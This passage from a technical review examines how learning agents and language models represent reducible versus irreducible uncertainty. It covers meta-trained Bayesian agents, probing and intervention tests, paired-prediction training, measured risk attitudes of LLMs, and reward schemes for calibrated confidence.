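This peaks at 0.75 when $p = 1/2$. GX-Chen and colleagues prove the general result for any number of equally likely reward functions that each favour a different answer. The best policy gives all the favoured answers equally often, as long as the objective uses at least two draws.

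If 70% of users want $A$, the best policy for two draws gives $A$ 70% of the time, so its randomness reflects how divided the users are. Ordinary training at a low $\beta$ would erase this information. The match is exact only for two draws; with three, the share of $A$ falls to about 60%.

The method treats the distribution over reward functions the same way whether it represents real differences between users or the developer's ignorance of the right reward. During training, the policy receives rewards from different functions without being told which one applies. GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that this diversity doesn't sacrifice expected reward is true when users split evenly. But when 70% of users want $A$ and each sees only one answer, a policy that always gives $A$ satisfies 70% of them, while the diverse policy, which gives $A$ 70% of the time, satisfies 58%. The diverse policy is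 better when a user can compare several answers, or when a developer expects to learn later what each user wants.

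## Testing whether a trained network holds the distinction

A policy that varies its answers might be tracking how divided its users are, or it might just be imprecise, and the answers alone may not show which. Researchers can check whether a network represents reducible and irreducible uncertainty separately by testing the agent's choices, reading its internal activity, or changing that activity to see whether the choices change. Small agents trained on many random tasks behave almost exactly as a Bayesian would, and their memories contain the information needed to tell an untested coin from a fair one. There is much less evidence that the agents use reducible uncertainty as a separate quantity.

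### Three levels of evidence

Suppose an agent with memory has watched two coins. One landed heads in 49 of 98 tosses and the other in one of two. The agent predicts heads with probability 1/2 for both.

A researcher could record the network's activity in many cases like this and train a second program, called a probe, to calculate the reducible uncertainty from that activity. If the probe works on new cases, the activity contains the information, but the agent may never use it. The probe may also be calculating the uncertainty itself, for instance by counting tosses that the network has only stored.

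Behaviour gives a different kind of evidence. If the agent chooses differently between the two coins, something correlated with the distinction must affect its choices, but that could be a cruder quantity, such as the number of times the agent has seen each coin.

The strongest evidence comes from altering the activity that the probe reads, so that the well-tested coin registers as almost untested, and checking whether the agent's choices change accordingly. If they do, the agent uses that activity. However, other parts of the network may carry the same information, and a large change can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, where its reaction is weak evidence of how it normally works.

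### Equal averages, unequal experience

The simplest behavioural test is to give the agent options with equal averages but more data on one of them. Suppose the agent initially considered every bias equally likely and can choose either coin on each of its two remaining tosses. Its expected return is 1.05 if it starts with the barely tested coin and 1.0025 if it starts with the well-tested one. With only one toss left, the expected return is 0.5 for either coin. An agent that maximises expected return should therefore prefer the barely tested coin with two tosses left and be indifferent with one. An agent that still prefers that coin on the last toss may simply favour unfamiliar options, while one that avoids it then may be averse to ambiguity.

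The researcher should choose the earlier tosses, because an agent that chose for itself might have stopped sampling a coin after bad luck.

An agent could pass this test by counting tries and the tosses left, without estimating noise. A harder version also varies the noise. For example, the earlier quiet and noisy options have noise variances of 1 and 9, and each has a reducible variance of 1. The table shows which option different rules favour when two choices remain, assuming the agent knows the noise levels and at first expects an average reward of 0 from both.

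| What the agent favours | Both options untried | Each tried four times, with rewards averaging 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest tries | No preference | No preference |
| Largest total variance | Noisy | Noisy |
| Largest reducible variance | No preference | Noisy |
| Highest expected return over both choices | Quiet | Noisy |

At the start, one reward from the quiet option is more informative. After four tries, the reducible variance is 0.2 for the quiet option and 0.69 for the noisy one, so another try of the noisy option is worth more. An agent must account for both kinds of uncertainty to make this switch for the right reason. However, choosing correctly after four tries adds only about 0.016 to the expected return, so training gives an agent little incentive to learn to do so.

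### Two tosses instead of one

Unlike a prediction for one toss, a prediction for two can separate the known coin from the unknown one. The probability of two heads is the average of $p^2$, which is 1/4 for the known coin and 1/3 for the unknown one. The difference is the reducible variance:

$$P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{1}{12}$$

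Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *The Neural Testbed* with a coin that always lands heads or always lands tails, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. The contrast grows with longer runs. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two beliefs that both give tails a probability of 1/3 on a single toss. The probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 if the coin has a known bias, but still 1/3 if it always lands the same way.

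The test depends on what the network outputs. If it has a memory and predicts the next toss, a researcher can show it one head and read its next prediction, which should be 1/2 for the known coin and 2/3 for the unknown one. A plain network without memory gives the same prediction each time, which is why *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) argues that such networks don't distinguish real ambiguity from a lack of data. It proposes giving the network an extra random input, so that different values produce different plausible predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) builds reinforcement-learning agents this way. If half of these predictions give heads a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the probability of two heads is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a coin known to be fair.

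If a policy outputs only actions, a tester has to infer its prediction from how it bets. For example, the tester could offer it a choice between a sure 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 if both tosses land heads. An agent that maximises expected return should take the bet on the unknown coin and refuse it on the known one. It should do the same for a bet on two tails, which would rule out a mere expectation that unfamiliar coins land heads. But a policy that has never seen such bets in training might choose arbitrarily.

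Osband and colleagues tested whether common methods for estimating uncertainty get joint predictions right. They generated random two-class problems, trained a network on each, and measured how far its predictions were from the true probabilities, for single inputs and for ten inputs together. The table shows five of the seven methods.

| Method | Error on single inputs | Error on ten inputs together |
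|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with fixed random functions added | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Slow sampling method that approximates Bayes' rule | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Judged by single predictions, the methods are nearly equal. On joint predictions, the plain ensemble was hardly better than a single network.

Osband and colleagues then used every method except the slow sampling one to choose among 1,000 options for 50,000 steps. Total reward lost correlated strongly with a method's joint error but not significantly with its single-input error. The agents chose by Thompson sampling, which acts directly on each method's spread of predictions, so the result shows that joint predictions matter when an agent uses them, but not that a policy network learns to make them by itself.

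### Learning from pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the two-toss test into a training method. They give a network two independent answers to the same input and train it to predict both, letting it see the first answer before it predicts the second. If the network already knows the true odds, the first answer doesn't help. Otherwise it should use that answer to improve its prediction, which Johnson and colleagues call cheating. For an answer $y$, the amount of cheating gives the variance

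$$P(y)\,\big[P(\text{second} = y \mid \text{first} = y) - P(y)\big]$$

For heads on the unknown coin, this is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12, and for the known coin it is 0.

They prove that the formula gives the average squared gap between the network's probability and the true one if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated (pairs it gives a 30% probability occur 30% of the time). Unlike ensemble disagreement, this also detects errors caused by a network being too small. In the earlier example with two lights, the linear models in an ensemble would all predict 1/2. But two rewards for the same lights always match, and a model trained on pairs could learn this. The formula would then give 1/4, the model's actual squared error.

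Johnson and colleagues tested the method on images that more than 50 people had labelled, then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels. An ensemble's squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014. For the best network trained on pairs, the squared error rose from 0.052 to 0.150, and its estimate of that error rose from 0.054 to 0.153.

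They also tried the method on imitation in a version of Frozen Lake, where an expert crosses a lake while avoiding an unsafe patch. The expert always knows where the patch is, but the network is shown its location only half the time. Suppose the patch is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and experts who cross always use the safe side. When the patch is hidden, a network that imitates crossings chooses each side equally often, and its choice is unsafe half the time. But if the network is shown one expert crossing on the left, it can infer that the left is safe and that another expert who crosses will go left too. Seeing an expert take a path around the lake, by contrast, does not raise the probability that another will take it, provided that experts take that path equally often wherever the patch is.

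The method therefore compares a path's probability before and after the network is shown an expert taking that path, and rejects the path if the ratio of the two probabilities differs from 1 by more than 0.05. In the published examples, the network crossed the lake when the patch was visible and went around when it wasn't. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept.

Developers can't apply the method to a finished agent without further training. If they trained a separate pair predictor afterwards, they would be measuring what that predictor has learned, not what the agent's policy represents. They would also need two independent rewards for the same action in the same situation. A simulator can provide these by restarting from a saved state with a new random seed, but a robot in the real world usually can't return to exactly the same situation.

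### Why meta-training leads towards Bayes

Networks can also learn to track uncertainty without any special output for it. In meta-training, each episode has a hidden property, such as a coin's bias $p$, drawn from a fixed distribution. Training maximises the average return over all episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid p, \pi]\big]$$

The agent never sees $p$, so its policy $\pi$ can depend only on what has happened so far in the episode. The best such policy is Bayes-optimal by definition, with the distribution of tasks as its prior. For example, if every bias is equally likely, heads comes up on the second toss in two thirds of the episodes that begin with heads. A network trained to predict the tosses therefore does best by giving heads a probability of 2/3 in those episodes, even though nobody programmed it with Bayes' rule. A trained network will follow the best policy if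 it can represent that policy and training finds it.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, with 20 steps per episode. In the prediction tasks, the network gave probabilities for the next observation, such as a coin toss, one of three categories or a normally distributed number. In the bandit tasks, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown average rewards. For each task, they trained ten networks with memory and compared them with Bayesian solutions. The Bayesian agent for the bandit tasks used Gittins indices, which closely approximate the optimal strategy when the number of steps is fixed.

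The trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the Bayesian ones, and they earned nearly the same rewards in the bandit tasks. The ten networks for each task differed early in training but converged on the same behaviour. Replacing the memory with a short window of recent steps sharply reduced performance.

Comparing rewards is a less sensitive test than comparing predictions. In the two-toss example with equal averages, starting with the wrong coin lowers the expected reward by less than 0.05, so an agent could make some of these choices badly and still earn nearly the best possible total.

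### Comparing the network's memory with Bayesian beliefs

Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the agents work internally. They treated each agent as a machine that updates its state after each observation and produces an output from that state. For the coin tasks, the Bayesian agent's state is the number of heads and tails so far, while the network's state is the activity in its memory. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's so that both the updates and the outputs match.

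The test had four steps:

1. Give both agents the same observations, and in bandit tasks the same actions and rewards, and record their states.
2. Reduce the network's state to as many main directions of variation as there are numbers in the Bayesian state, between two and four.
3. Train a small network on 500 episodes to translate one agent's states into the other's, and measure its average squared error on 500 new episodes. This error is the state dissimilarity.
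4. Put the translated state into the other agent and compare the resulting output with the original one. The difference is the output dissimilarity.

Mikulik and colleagues ran the test in both directions. When they translated the network's states into Bayesian ones, both dissimilarities were low. When they translated Bayesian states into the network's, the outputs didn't always match. They suspect that the trained networks stored more information than they needed. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so the Bayesian agent ends up in the same state after both, but the network may end up in different states. If it does, no translation can recover both network states from the single Bayesian one.

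In the bandit tasks, the state dissimilarity of untrained networks was often not significantly different from that of trained networks. A large memory network with random weights tends to reach a different state for each history, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. A low state dissimilarity therefore shows that the history is recoverable, but it doesn't show that training taught the network to summarise that history as a belief.

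Counts contain what an agent needs to distinguish the two coins. One head in two tosses and ten heads in 20 give the same prediction but different counts, and the reducible variance is larger for the shorter history. In the coin-prediction tasks, however, the number of tosses always equals the step number, so a network can adjust its learning rate correctly by tracking time. Bandit tasks are more demanding because the number of tries for each option depends on the agent's choices. But none of the 14 tasks varied the noise independently of the average. In the tasks with normal distributions, the noise level was fixed, and in the others, the same unknown quantities determined both the average and the noise. A network could therefore solve all the tasks without separately estimating irreducible uncertainty.

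### Training the memory to predict

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, asked whether a different training signal brings the network's states closer to Bayesian ones. They compared two agents with narrow layers of the same size. The standard agent learned its memory and policy together from rewards. In the other agent, the memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and passed its summary through the narrow layer to a separate policy network.

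The tasks included a two-option bandit and the Tiger problem, in which an agent chooses between two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives −100. The agent can first listen for the tiger, at a reward of −1 each time, and in the harder version each report is right only 70% of the time. Listening again reduces the uncertainty about where the tiger is, but the next report is as unreliable as the last. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 10/11 sure that the tiger isn't behind it, which takes three matching reports at 70% accuracy. In the dynamic version, the tiger may also move between steps.

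Another task, the oracle bandit, has ten ordinary options, one with a reward of 5 and nine with a reward of 1. The reward from an eleventh option shows which of the ten gives 5, so trying it once removes all the uncertainty.

Both agents came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but only the agent with the prediction module did so on the hardest Tiger task and the oracle bandit. On the oracle bandit, the standard agent learned to try the eleventh option first but didn't consistently use the information that option revealed.

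The table shows the state dissimilarity, multiplied by 100, when Kuo and colleagues translated Bayesian states into the agents' states. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Task | Narrow layer, standard agent | Narrow layer, with prediction module | Memory layer, standard agent | Memory layer, with prediction module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option bandit | 5.38 | 0.81 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.44 | 20.65 |
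| Oracle bandit | 51.29 | 2.33 | 53.72 | 39.33 |

The prediction module had a clear advantage in the narrow layer, but in the memory layer of the two-option bandit, the standard agent was closer to the Bayesian states. A poor match when translating Bayesian states into an agent's states doesn't mean the agent lacks the belief. When Kuo and colleagues translated in the other direction, the standard agent's narrow layer gave the smaller error on several tasks, including an easier Tiger task (0.08, against 0.31 with the prediction module). In those tasks, the standard agent seems to hold the belief along with other details of the history, as Mikulik and colleagues suspected their agents did.

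The researchers connect the more compact representation with better performance on unfamiliar tasks. When they raised the accuracy of the Tiger reports from 70% to 80% after training, the agent with the prediction module scored −15.9 on average, compared with −25.6 for the standard agent. But the two agents had different training signals, so the more compact representation may not have caused the better score.

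### Changing the belief

Both studies used a simple form of intervention to measure output dissimilarity. The researchers put a translated Bayesian state into the trained network and recorded what it did. In Mikulik and colleagues' networks, the outputs matched only partly. In the oracle bandit, Kuo and colleagues found that the return changed less with the prediction module (0.033 on average) than without it (0.120).

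This is weak causal evidence about the two kinds of uncertainty. Inserting a whole belief changes the expected reward, the reducible uncertainty and everything else at once, so a change in behaviour can't be attributed to any one of them. In the agent with the prediction module, the policy also gets all its information from the narrow layer, so changing that layer was bound to affect its choices.

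A more specific experiment would change only how certain the agent is. Suppose a network has seen one head in two tosses, and the researcher shifts its state to the one it would have after 10 heads in 20. Its prediction for the next toss should stay at 1/2. If that toss lands heads, the following prediction should rise to about 0.52, instead of the 0.6 expected without the shift. Random shifts of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect.

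A test for separate estimates of noise and ignorance would need training tasks in which the noise varies independently of the average reward. Suppose the network's reducible variance and noise variance are both 1, so a new reward should move its estimate halfway towards that reward. Doubling the reducible variance should increase this fraction to 2/3, while doubling the noise variance should reduce it to 1/3. If the network stored only the total variance, both changes would have the same effect, because each raises the total from 2 to 3.

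## Risk attitudes and stated confidence in language models

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between gambles, or to state how confident it is in an answer. Most models answer consistently enough for researchers to measure their attitudes to risk, but the results depend on the prompt and sometimes on the task. Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. This training rewards the model for judging its total uncertainty, so it can succeed without teaching the model to distinguish its own ignorance from chance.

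### Questionnaires and lotteries

Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. Two were base models trained only to predict text (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), and two were versions of these trained further to follow instructions. The other two were a model specialised in mathematics and a reasoning model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1.

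The first test was a 13-item personal-finance questionnaire. One item offers a game-show contestant a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, scored from 1 for the cash to 4 for the 5% chance. With a neutral prompt, the models' total scores ranged from 22.7 to 27.8, all in the questionnaire's "average" band. Wang and colleagues describe this as risk-neutral, but they don't mean that the models maximise expected winnings. On the game-show item, an agent that did so would choose the 5% chance, which is worth $5,000 on average, and get the highest possible score for risk-taking.

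A common objection to such tests is that the answers depend on wording. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 22.7 under the neutral prompt to 44.6 when the prompt encouraged risk-taking, and fell to 15.9 when the prompt encouraged caution. That range is more than five times the largest difference between models under the neutral prompt. The base models' scores changed less. The base Llama model's score differed by about 10 points between the two tones, compared with 27 for its instruction-tuned version.

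These shifts only partly support the objection, because a model that answers boldly when told to be bold is following an instruction. It would be more worrying if the answers changed when the instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over five phrasings of each tone, so the averages don't show how much the phrasing mattered.

The second test used pairs of lotteries with stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or $200 against a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. The researchers then looked for a utility function, which assigns a value to each payoff, that would explain a model's choices. If $U$ is the average utility of a lottery, the probability of choosing the riskier lottery $R$ over the safer one $S$ is

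$$P(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(U(R)-U(S))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the model picks the option with the higher utility. A utility function that flattens as payoffs grow produces risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, for example, an even chance of $100 or $200 is worth the same as a sure $141, although it pays $150 on average.

The table shows how often the best of many utility functions correctly predicted choices the researchers had not used to fit it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

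| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the less predictable models follow a more complicated rule. These models may instead choose inconsistently, which would lower prediction accuracy in the same way. Asking each question several times would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, a fitted risk attitude provides very little information about the reasoning model, though it is informative for the two instruction-tuned models.

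### Training a model to take more or less risk

Wang and colleagues also tried to give the models particular attitudes to risk. They generated sample choices from six target utility functions, some risk-averse and one risk-seeking. Fine-tuning on these samples brought the models' choices closer to the target, but putting up to 40 of them in the prompt didn't. Of the two fine-tuning methods, direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, was more effective. After this training, the models agreed with their targets on 85–98% of new pairs, depending on the model and the target.

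The new attitudes carried over only partly to other subjects. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the model trained to seek risk gave the boldest answers about money, but the training affected answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life less. That model also rated risky situations as less dangerous than the other versions did. Training on lotteries with stated odds therefore seems to have changed the model's judgement of danger as well as its willingness to accept it.

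### Six models in three tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to measure judgement and willingness separately. They gave six commercial and open models, and 100 people, three simulated tasks:

- steering a drone across a grid in a hidden wind, where pilots who corrected for drift more often counted as more cautious;
- assigning an urgency level to a patient whose vital signs changed over time;
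- dividing money among assets with low, medium and high volatility after seeing their recent prices.

In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed its decision on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive. They used 100 trials per model and task to fit a curve that gives the expected decision at each danger rating. They measured risk attitude as the average height of this curve.

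In separate trials, they repeated identical conditions 30 times. Most models responded consistently. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, averaged over the tasks, and Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time. Some models' ratings were less stable. When Qwen3-Max rated the same drone conditions repeatedly, the standard deviation of its ratings was about half their average.

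Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in every task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious of the five, followed by DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was more cautious than all five in the triage and investment tasks, but more aggressive than all five in the drone task.

Sun and colleagues report that the models' rankings agree perfectly across the three tasks (Kendall's W = 1, p = 0.017), but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, W falls to 0.62 and the p-value rises to about 0.10. The researchers excluded Grok 4 because of its results, so the perfect agreement between the triage and investment rankings of all six models (p = 0.003) is better evidence of a stable attitude.

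Another objection is that a model's stated choices may not match its actions. Only the drone task, of the three, scored a sequence of actions instead of a single final decision, and Grok 4 went from most cautious to most aggressive there. This fits the objection, but the tasks also differ in subject and scoring, and the other five models kept their order.

The drone results are also harder to interpret because the models rated the danger only after the flight, when they could see their collisions and remaining battery. A model that flew cautiously and hit nothing might rate the course as safer for that reason, so its rating could be a result of its caution instead of a judgement that guided it.

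The method also assumes that all models use the danger scale the same way. Suppose two models always make the same investments, but one rates every market 20 points more dangerous. That model's investments look bolder at any given rating, so it gets a more aggressive score.

The models' attitudes covered only a narrow part of the human range. Sun and colleagues think this is because training on human feedback averages out people's preferences. But they didn't test any base models, and six models would probably span a narrower range than 100 people anyway.

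Neither study measured attitudes to unknown odds separately. The lotteries stated all their odds, while the three tasks mixed hidden conditions with chance. A model could therefore be more or less cautious in a choice like Ellsberg's than it was in these studies.

### Grades that reward guessing

On a right-or-wrong test, a correct answer scores 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", scores 0. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and declining scores nothing, so the model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

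Some of these errors start before reinforcement learning. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it from other facts. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This uncertainty is reducible, since more repetitions of the date in the training text would remove it. But right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward the model for indicating that it hasn't learned the date.

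"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer, while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong verifier builds the same incentive directly into training.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question. A correct answer would still earn 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0, but a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is then worth

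$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match its formula.) With a 75% threshold, a model that calls the toss of a fair coin expects to lose 1 point, so it should decline. The same is true for the untested coin of unknown bias.

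### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

For an answer that has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

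The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to report is the true probability of being correct. The average reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer that is easier to judge.

This second property depends on the form of the reward. If the reward were only the squared-error penalty, the model could avoid all penalties by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. A logarithmic penalty has the same weakness even with the extra point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. (If the verifier makes mistakes, the best confidence to report is the probability that it accepts the answer.)

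Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

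| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

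After the model was trained for correctness alone, its calibration error equalled its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other questions, just as it would if the model always claimed complete certainty. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration holds for the other questions, but on HotpotQA the error fell from 53% to 37%, largely because the model became more accurate.

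The new reward almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Changing the prompt helped much less. When the researchers told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, its error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The new reward also reduced error less outside the training task, where the error was still large, at 0.21. On some of those questions, the trained model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 1.

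Reading a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its final answer would avoid the need for this training, but it worked poorly for the model trained only for correctness. The calibration error was 0.36, hardly better than that of the model's stated confidence. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer before writing it out, so it assigns very high probabilities to the final words even when its reasoning was a guess.

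Even perfect calibration wouldn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a model has to call one toss, the best confidence is 1/2 and the expected reward is 1/4 for both the known coin and the untested one. The remaining squared-error penalty is $p(1-p)$, or 1/4, which is the total variance of the toss. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

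### Signs of the distinction inside a model

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked in a model's internal activity for signs of whether more knowledge would reduce its uncertainty. They compared the text "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one correct continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A model can be unsure of the next word in both cases, but more knowledge would help only in the first.

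Since nobody knows the true probabilities of words in ordinary text, the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They counted a small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if the larger model was confident, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model was also unsure. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's activity alone.

To ensure that the probes didn't just measure the small model's uncertainty, the researchers compared tokens for which its predictions had similar entropy, between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the preceding tokens across the two groups. The table shows how well a linear probe separated the groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

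| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Question-and-answer forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 65 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The probes were trained only on Wikipedia, so their success on other texts suggests that they weren't relying entirely on features of that site. For the LLaMA models on Wikipedia, the small model's entropy alone scored only 0.54. But the main test was easier than real use because it left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately confident. When the researchers included them, accuracy for the larger LLaMA pair fell from about 85% to 75%.

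The labels also count anything the large model hasn't learned as chance. If neither model has learned an obscure birthday, both are unsure and the date is labeled aleatoric, although it is a fixed fact. As with the probes on smaller agents, these results show that the information is present but don't establish that the model uses it when it answers.

### Whether a model copies a hint

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that examples in a prompt can reduce a model's epistemic uncertainty. No example, however, can improve a prediction about a fair coin. Ahdritz and colleagues built a test on this difference. They take a text whose next token is uncertain, add one of the model's own guesses, and show the model the unfinished text again as if it began a new document. A model that lacks knowledge should tend to copy the guess. If many continuations are possible,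 one example shouldn't change the model's prediction much. This method resembles the paired-prediction test, but it uses the model's own guess in place of a second real observation.

The researchers first tried this on a small model trained on artificial questions with one-bit answers. For some questions, they chose the answer at random once and then kept it fixed. For the others, they drew a new answer every time, with both answers equally likely. The trained model copied the hint for the first kind and ignored it for the second. But the first bit of every question indicated its kind, so the model didn't have to work that out. It also copied wrong hints as readily as right ones.

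On ordinary text, the test worked moderately well for the LLaMA models, scoring 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. It failed for the Pythia models, scoring 0.53 to 0.54. Removing the marker that separates documents lowered the score for one pair of LLaMA models from 0.68 to 0.56. The test doesn't require a larger model, but a developer would have to check that it works on each new model before relying on it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) cites Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024), who instead use iterative prompting to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

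### Choosing when to find out more

A reward for accurate confidence can teach a model to treat the two coins differently if the model can gather evidence before it answers. Suppose it may watch one toss before calling the next. For the unknown coin, it should call the side it saw, which has a 2/3 probability of coming up again. This raises its expected reward from 1/4 to 4/9, a gain of 7/36, or about 0.19. Watching the known coin does not raise the expected reward. If watching a toss reduced the reward by 0.1, the best policy would be to watch the unknown coin before answering and to answer immediately for the known one.

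Right-or-wrong grading of single answers doesn't give a model this opportunity. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also gives no credit for asking the user to clarify a question, even when the reply would resolve the uncertainty.

Sun and colleagues' triage task let models decide immediately or wait for more readings. Waiting gave a model more evidence but delayed the patient's treatment. The analysis used only the final danger rating and urgency level, so it doesn't show whether the models waited longer when further readings were more informative.

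A more direct test would be to run a bandit task in text on a model before and after reinforcement learning, showing it the reward after each choice. This would show whether the training changed how the model explores. Wang and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models can't show this, because the models were given the odds of each lottery and never saw the results of their choices.
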